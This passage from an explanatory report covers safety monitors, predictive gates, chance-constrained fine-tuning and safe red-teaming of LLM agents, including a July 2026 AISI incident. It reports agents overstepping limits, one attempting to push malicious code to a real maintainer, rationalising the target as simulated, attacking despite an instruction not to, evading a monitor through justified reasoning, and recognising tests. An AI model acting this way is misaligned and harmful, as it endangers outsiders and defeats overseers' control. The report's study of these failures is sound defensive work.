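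Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, instead use labelled examples to learn a safe region in the space of a model's internal representations. The region has flat faces, so checking whether a reply is inside takes one inequality per face. If a representation falls outside, the method moves it back before the model produces the next word. The learned region classified between 84% and 91% of test cases correctly on three small models from 2023 and 2024. The method does not give a limit on the chance of error for a new prompt.

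Conformal methods only count errors, so they don't require a distance measure. This allowed Prinster and colleagues to apply Conformal Policy Control to a language model.

### ProbGuard: forecasting the rest of a run

Another way to avoid measuring distance is to sort an agent's situations into a few categories and count what tends to happen next. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) argues for stating agents' safety rules as probabilities, for instance that the chance of reading data without authentication must stay below 0.01. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that enforces rules of this kind. (An unrelated paper, also called *ProbGuard* (2026), describes a system that estimates the risk of a reply from the model's output probabilities for its first few tokens.) The monitor works in four steps:

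1. An expert writes yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an *abstract state*, and the expert marks some states as unsafe.
2. The developer records many runs and counts how often each state follows each other state. These frequencies define a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.
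3. As the agent works, the monitor computes the probability that the run will reach an unsafe state from the current state.
4. If that probability is above a set limit, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Suppose a cooking robot has three states: cooking, finished and unsafe, where unsafe means that it has left a lit stove alone for too long. The recorded runs contain 100 transitions from the cooking state. In 78 of them the robot was still cooking at the next step, in 20 it had finished and in 2 it had become unsafe. ProbGuard adds one to each possible count, so that a transition nobody has seen yet doesn't get a probability of zero. The counts become 79, 21 and 3, out of 103. If r is the probability that a robot now cooking will end up in the unsafe state, then

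r = 3/103 + (79/103) × r

and r is 3/24, or 12.5%. With a limit of 10%, the monitor intervenes. The raw counts would have given 2/22, or 9.1%, and the robot could have carried on, so with this little data the decision depends on the added counts. Since r covers the rest of the run, the limit plays the role of δ and not of α.

ProbGuard has a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. With enough recorded runs, the estimate r̂ is close to the true value with a chosen confidence, such as 95%:

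P(|r̂ − r| ≤ ε) ≥ 0.95

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that their household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs to estimate risk within a margin of error of ε = 0.1. Even that margin is too wide for a risk limit of 10%, because the developer could be confident of meeting the limit only if the estimated risk were zero. By their formula, reducing ε to 0.01 would take roughly 10 to 100 times as many visits to each state.

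The guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. It assumes that the abstract states contain everything relevant to what happens next, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the cooking state doesn't record whether the robot is in the kitchen. The true risk might be 2.5% when the robot is there and 22.5% when it isn't, and the monitor would report 12.5% for both if they were equally common. Splitting the state in two would fix this, but collecting more data would not. The recorded runs also come from an agent without the monitor, so the frequencies may be wrong once warnings change the agent's behaviour.

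Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs per task in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results. The first test used simulated household tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model.

| Response to a high predicted risk | Risk limit | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
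| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent kept the rate of unsafe outcomes below every limit, but at the strictest limit the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but the rate of unsafe outcomes exceeded the 10% limit because the agent could ignore the warnings. For every 100 completed tasks, there were about 68 unsafe outcomes without the monitor, 29 with warnings and 25 with the strictest stopping rule. Warnings were therefore almost as safe per completed task as the strictest stopping rule, and the agent completed more than four times as many tasks with them.

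The second test used driving software in a simulator. With a limit of 70%, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before each violation. At 50% the false-alarm rate was 75%, and at 30% every safe drive triggered an alarm. The only usable limit of the three let the car continue with up to a 70% predicted chance of a violation, which can work for early warning but which few people would accept as a safety constraint.

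### Does forecasting make agents safer?

A language model can also forecast the consequences of an action directly, without abstract states or recorded runs. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts by comparing three settings. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, it could ask for one and decide what to do with it. In the third, a gate checked the forecast for each eligible action, and the agent had to revise any action the gate blocked.

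They ran four agents in two simulated environments, and each model also made its own forecasts. HarnessAudit contains digital office work with rules about tools, access and information. Its safety adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each breach. IS-Bench contains household tasks. Its confirmed safe success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and the checks confirmed it did so safely.

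| Model | Safety adherence, office work: none / optional / gate | Task completion, office work: none / gate | Confirmed safe success, household: none / optional / gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 73.40 / 85.10 | 83.63 / 82.41 | 22.98% / 24.22% / 22.36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 70.12 / 72.20 | 88.07 / 88.16 | 20.38% / 20.00% / 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 62.54 / 74.50 | 85.69 / 77.26 | 28.29% / 28.86% / 21.15% |
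| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 75.12 / 78.29 | 89.81 / 85.15 | 27.50% / 22.00% / 26.00% |

The gate improved safety adherence in office work for all four models. In the household tasks, it raised confirmed safe success for Gemini and lowered it for the other three. The drops for Qwen and GPT are too small to mean much. Qwen's percentages fit a total of 161 runs, which would make its drop a single run. GPT's rate rose slightly, from 29.44% to 31.62%, when Zhao and colleagues left out runs whose outcome the checks could not determine. GLM's drop was larger, but the percentages suggest only about 150 runs per setting, and with so few runs chance could explain it. The household results are stronger evidence that the gate's benefit is unreliable than that the gate does harm.

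Gating also increased token use. The average office task used about 850,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the gate and 135,000 without it, a ratio of 6.3. The ratio for the household tasks was about 3.2.

Letting agents request forecasts did little to improve safety. In office work, agents requested one in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards. But the recorded share of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%, and zero for GPT.

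One reason is that the forecasts missed many dangers. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs and found that high accuracy often went with low *recall*, the share of risky actions that a model detects. For example, if 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a model flags 20 of them with no false alarms, its accuracy is 97% but its recall is 40%. The tests looked up to six actions ahead in office work and three in household tasks, and several models had much lower recall beyond the first action. To forecast that far ahead, a model has to anticipate the agent's later choices as well as their effects.

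Blocked agents can also try again. If a gate misses 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, an agent that makes five unsafe proposals has a 23% chance of getting at least one through. A miss rate measured on single proposals therefore understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same selection effect as in safe exploration, where planners tend to favour actions that the model overrates.

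Zhao and colleagues also tampered with the forecasts that Qwen received in office work. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The gate still used the original risk judgement, so the safety gain did not come from the explanations. When they reversed the judgements as well, adherence reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a high adherence score alone is weak evidence that a guard can detect danger. A fairer test would compare the guard with one that blocks the same number of actions at random.

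Better forecasts of each action's immediate result might not help much either. In a further test, the system tried each action in a separate copy of the environment before allowing it. Adherence was 84.7 and completion 78.3, no better than with ordinary forecasts, because violations still occurred later in the runs.

### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Monitors and gates check a model's behaviour while it is in use. Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint earlier, during *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a new task. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless.

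Their method needs a fixed set of safety examples, each a prompt with a safe reply. For every example, the degradation Δ measures how much less likely the safe reply has become:

Δ = log(probability before fine-tuning) − log(probability now)

An example counts as a violation if Δ is above a threshold τ, and the share of violations must not exceed α. The main experiments use τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, so at most 5% of the safe replies may lose more than about 9.5% of their original probability.

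This share changes in jumps as examples cross the threshold, which gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the jump with a ramp:

max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0)

The ramp is never negative and is at least 1 for every violation. By Markov's inequality again, if its average over the examples is at most α, the share of violations is also at most α. With β = 10, as in the experiments, the ramp is 10Δ for examples that got worse and zero for the rest. The constraint then requires the average worsening to be at most 0.005, and improvements on other examples can't offset it. This is stricter than the original constraint. If 4 of 100 examples worsen by 0.2 and the rest improve, only 4% are violations, but the ramp averages 0.08, so the method has to correct the model.

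Let g be the average of the ramp minus α, so that the constraint holds when g is at most zero. At each training step, the method checks how fast the ordinary update would increase g. If the increase is within the permitted amount, the update goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the method subtracts just enough of the gradient of g, the direction in which g rises fastest, to bring the increase down to that amount. With the paper's settings, if g is −0.02, it may rise by up to 0.02 in one step, and if g is above zero, it must return to zero in one step. These calculations are exact only for very small steps and for the full set of safety examples. In practice, the method estimates g from small random batches, so the constraint can fail during training. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a safety margin to make this less likely.

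The experiments tested the method on three models and three tasks. Harmful prompts and replies made up half of the training data. An automatic classifier judged the models' replies to 700 new harmful prompts. The differences were clearest on school mathematics problems. In those results, "before" refers to the model after a first round of safety training.

| Model | Harmful replies: before / ordinary fine-tuning / constrained | Correct answers: before / ordinary fine-tuning / constrained |
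|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% / 63.7% / 36.0% | 17.0% / 63.3% / 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% / 68.1% / 54.8% | 25.0% / 30.0% / 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% / 89.4% / 79.4% | 17.5% / 35.5% / 26.8% |

Constrained fine-tuning kept the rate of harmful replies close to its starting level while the models still learned some mathematics. The smallest model, though, improved less than half as much as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Some rival methods produced fewer harmful replies in individual tests but usually learned less. For example, SafeLoRA on Qwen-3.5-9B gave harmful replies 50.1% of the time and got 25.8% of answers correct. On the two easier tasks, classifying film reviews and news articles, the constrained models were at least 90% accurate, and their harmful reply rates again stayed near the starting level. When the share of harmful data in the film review task rose from 5%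 to 50%, the smallest model's harmful reply rate rose from 42.5% to 54.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint. The method roughly doubles the time per training step.

The constraint measures change from a reference model, so an α of 5% does not mean that 5% of replies are harmful. The reference models here were poor. For two of the three, the first round of safety training had increased the rate of harmful replies, from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama.

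The constraint also allows up to 5% of the examples in a fixed data set to exceed the threshold, and it doesn't certify any future answer as safe. A new prompt may be unlike any in the data set. The model can also give a harmful reply to a familiar prompt, because keeping one safe reply as likely as before doesn't stop harmful ones from becoming more likely. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own replies instead, which would address this last problem. Even then, the measured rate would hold only for prompts like those in the data set, and an attacker can look for other kinds of prompts.

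## How can red-teaming look for failures without causing harm?

Developers can look for such prompts before an attacker finds them. In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the weakness. Unlike the engineer with the reactor, testers hope to see bad behaviour, but their tests must not hurt anyone. For example, they can't let an agent delete a customer's records to find out whether it would.

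The tester therefore has to keep two functions apart. Let f(x) measure how badly the system under test fails on test x, and let q(x) be the safety value of the test itself, which is low when the test harms people or other systems. A chatbot that insults a tester has failed, but it has done almost no harm. A test that floods a live service with requests can do harm without exposing any failure. Only harm done by the test counts as a violation, whatever the test reveals about f. The problem is then to

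maximise I(x) subject to P(q(x) ≥ h) ≥ 1 − α

where I(x) is the information that test x would add about f. Safe active learning for engines has the same form, with emissions in place of failures.

An engine's emissions and its fuel pressure are different quantities, but an agent's failure can itself be the harm. Suppose a tester runs an agent on a live system where every failure hurts someone. A test with an even chance of failure provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no result can. With α = 0.01, the tester may run only tests with at most a 1% chance of failure, and each of those provides at most 0.08 bits. Gaining one bit would take at least 13 such tests, and 13 independent tests at 1% have a 12% chance of hurting someone.

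To run the informative tests, the tester has to make failures unlikely to cause harm, for example by having the agent work on a copy of the system. If the agent has a 30% chance of failing, and one failure in 1,000 would have effects outside the copy, the chance of harm is 0.03% and the test easily meets the constraint.

### Methods that search for failures

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee et al., 2023) uses a Gaussian process to choose test prompts. It works within a budget, such as 20,000 queries for a pool of up to a million prompts, whereas many earlier methods sent the target every prompt they had and did not use the replies along the way.

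A classifier scores each reply from −1 to 1 for offensiveness, and a score above zero counts as a failure. The method represents each prompt as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far, and picks prompts with a high expected improvement. It penalizes prompts that resemble failures it has already found, since otherwise it could test only variants of one insult. A second version also replaces words in the prompts, using one Gaussian process to choose a prompt and another to choose the edit.

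With the same number of queries, the method generally found more failures, and more varied ones, than competing methods. It worked on several chatbots, GPT-3 and an image generator, all now outdated. Editing the prompts helped most. In one test, 39% of the edited prompts drew an offensive reply, compared with 12% for the best competing method and under 1% for random prompts. Without editing, the method sometimes did no better than choosing the most offensive prompts.

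Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can flag harmless replies. A search for high scores will tend to pick out these mistakes because of the selection effect described earlier. The query budget also limits only the number of queries, not the harm each one can do. This matters little when the worst outcome is an offensive reply that only a classifier reads, but an agent that can send email could do serious damage within the same budget.

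Later work has extended the search to agents. An agent usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a safe run one time and an unsafe run another. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches the tree of possible runs. Its program, BOA, covers a range of early branches and then concentrates on those most likely to turn out unsafe. It skips any run whose probability is below a set fraction of the probability of a typical run of the same length. BOA's safety score is the safe runs' share of the remaining probability.

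Suppose BOA keeps three safe runs, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and one unsafe run with a probability of 0.05. The score is 0.8/0.85, or 94%. But the skipped runs have a combined probability of 0.15, and if they were all unsafe, the agent's true risk would be 20% rather than 6%. BOA found unsafe runs that one-off and sampled tests had missed. It needs an isolated environment because it carries out the tool calls it explores, and its cut-off excludes rare runs without limiting how much harm the remaining runs may do.

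*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) treats value and safety as separate unknown functions, but assumes that both are linear. Its algorithm looks for the best option that meets a safety limit. To save measurements, it drops an option once it has shown that the option is unsafe or that a safe option is better. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final choice is at most ε worse than the best safe option and exceeds the safety limit by at most ε. During the search, however, the algorithm may measure unsafe options, because measuring them is one way to find out that they are unsafe. It would therefore suit a tester who works in a simulator, but not one whose tests can hurt people.

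None of these three methods limits the probability that an individual test causes harm. The constrained formula above is therefore a proposal that combines parts of red-teaming and safe active learning.

### Choosing among three tests

Suppose a company wants to test an agent that manages its servers. It runs the tests on a spare server that other staff also use, and it can accept a disruption of up to 10 minutes. Let q be 10 minus the disruption's length in minutes, with a threshold of zero and α = 0.01. A model has predicted the disruption from each of three candidate tests.

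| Test | Chance that the agent fails | Information | Predicted disruption (mean, standard deviation) | Margin (standard deviations) | Probability of safety | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.97 bits | 4, 4 minutes | 1.5 | 93.3% | No |
| B | 15% | 0.61 bits | 5, 2 minutes | 2.5 | 99.4% | Yes |
| C | 3% | 0.19 bits | 1, 1 minute | 9 | Over 99.99% | Yes |

The tester runs B, the more informative of the two permitted tests. A would be more informative still, and its predicted disruption is a minute shorter than B's, but that prediction is too uncertain for A to be permitted. If 20 tests have to split a total risk of δ = 0.05 equally, each may carry a risk of only 0.25%. The required margin is then 2.81 standard deviations, and only C is permitted.

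These probabilities come from a normal distribution, which wrongly allows negative disruption times. A gamma distribution has no negative values and a longer upper tail. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives B a 1.9% chance of causing a disruption longer than 10 minutes. B would then break the 1% limit even as a single test.

The tester could make A acceptable by rehearsing it on an isolated copy of the server. If the rehearsals left the mean at 4 minutes and reduced the standard deviation to 1.5, the margin would be four standard deviations. A would then pass under either distribution, even as one of 20 tests. But other people use the real server, so a disruption there might last up to three minutes longer than on the copy. Subtracting those three minutes from q reduces the margin to two standard deviations, so A fails again.

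The rehearsals may also make the live test unnecessary. If the agent would behave the same way on the real server as on the copy, the tester already knows whether it fails. The live test is worth its risk only if the agent might behave differently there.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that one of its tests had affected outsiders. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents based on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks over 122 runs. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

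In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a maintainer refused it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had started on 25 July.

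Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but the share differed greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

At these rates, 122 runs of Mythos 5 alone would include about 26 with unsanctioned actions, and 122 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would include three or four. The 8% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. The zero rate for the other five models is also weak evidence, since they had about nine runs each. Even if the runs were independent, nine without unsanctioned actions would be compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

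The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online. They also differed in difficulty. In some, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by going beyond its permitted scope. AISI thinks that such near-impossible tasks encourage agents to exceed their scope, although this also happened in runs with correct instructions.

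Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and two other models never did. The rate for Mythos 5 was almost three times its rate in the original test, even though the new figure counts only this action, the most serious one. A harm estimate based on one task can therefore be far too low for another.

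### Isolation, approval and prediction

Isolation would have stopped the July actions whatever the agents tried, because they would have had no way to reach the people they targeted. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A learned harm estimate can't meet that standard because it is a prediction of how a model will behave.

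The main drawback of isolation is that it makes tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In the simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, so it may behave differently on a real network. Newer Anthropic models took fewer unsanctioned actions than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had become safer or only better at recognising tests.

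Isolation can also fail. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Such an error affects every run that uses the same set-up. If 100 runs share a set-up and the chance of an error in it is one in 1,000, there is a 0.1% chance that all 100 are exposed, and otherwise none are. Engineers can check for this before the first run by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), also recommends limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly, and practice in shutting a test down.

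Human approval is slower, but it can cover actions that require the agent to reach the outside world. In July, an outsider who had never agreed to take part in the test stopped the most serious attempt. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If a member of the testing team had been required to approve every outgoing action, they could have stopped the July attempt before it reached anyone.

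Such a reviewer should judge the action and its destination rather than rely on the agent's explanation. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, from any model, supported this conclusion, which would have made the attack acceptable. They add that in a separate incident at Anthropic, a monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it.

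An agent's own assessment of harm is also a poor basis for a chance constraint, even when it is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often the model answered that an attack would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 in its notes, it continued the attack in every sample when it resumed the task in simulation. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. A separate model has to provide the estimate, and something other than the agent has to enforce the limit.

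A separate model might not have predicted the July actions either. AISI says it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, so its earlier tests would have given such a model no examples to learn from. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This is a form of drift, in which the same test became more dangerous because a more capable model was taking it.

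AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and redesigned tests. A learned harm estimate could help with this kind of monitoring, where other barriers would still be in place if the estimate failed to flag a problem.

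### When is a tolerated rate acceptable?

A chance constraint is most useful for the risk that remains after isolation, provided the harm is minor and testers can observe it often enough to check their estimate. The disruption to the spare server meets both conditions. Staff lose only ten minutes, and they can report it so that testers can correct their estimate before the next test.

When a test could cause severe harm, the tester should make that harm impossible by design or leave the test out. For instance, the tester could give a hospital's agent invented patient records and no connection to the real network. Setting a smaller α for worse outcomes, as suggested earlier, doesn't help here, because nobody could check the estimate. Suppose a tester wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of severe harm over 1,000 tests. Each test may then carry a risk of at most one in a billion, and by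 the 3/n rule it would take about three billion trials without severe harm to confirm that rate.

Isolation also fails at some rate, so it replaces one small probability of harm with another, but engineers can inspect a network connection directly, and its state doesn't depend on what the agent decides to do. A stronger objection is that cautious testing may miss failures that later harm users. This is a good reason to spend more on realistic isolated environments, but a weaker reason to expose outsiders to severe harm, since they have not agreed to the risk and the testers can't say how large it is.

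### Agents that look for unusual routes

In red-teaming, the harm estimate has to stay reliable while the tester looks for tests with uncertain outcomes and the agent under test looks for any way to complete its task. The tester chooses only the starting point, so the harm depends on the agent's later actions, which may include some the tester never considered.

Suppose 95% of an agent's attempts at a task follow familiar routes, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, and 5% follow unusual routes with a 10% chance. The average risk per attempt is about 0.6%, within a 1% limit. Now suppose the familiar routes stop working on a harder task, and half of the attempts are unusual. The average risk rises to about 5%, although no route has become more dangerous. An estimate from the easier task would be too low by a factor of more than eight.

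The tester can reduce this error by applying the estimate to each outgoing action as well as to the whole test, and by blocking kinds of action that the estimate has never covered. But blocking them keeps the unusual routes out of the data, so the estimate never improves for those routes. A low rate of harmful actions may also reflect obstacles in the environment more than restraint by the agent. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack in the simulated scenarios, the main reason they wrote in their reasoning was that it would be impractical, not that it was harmful or out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that these models could take such actions more often where obstacles are smaller.
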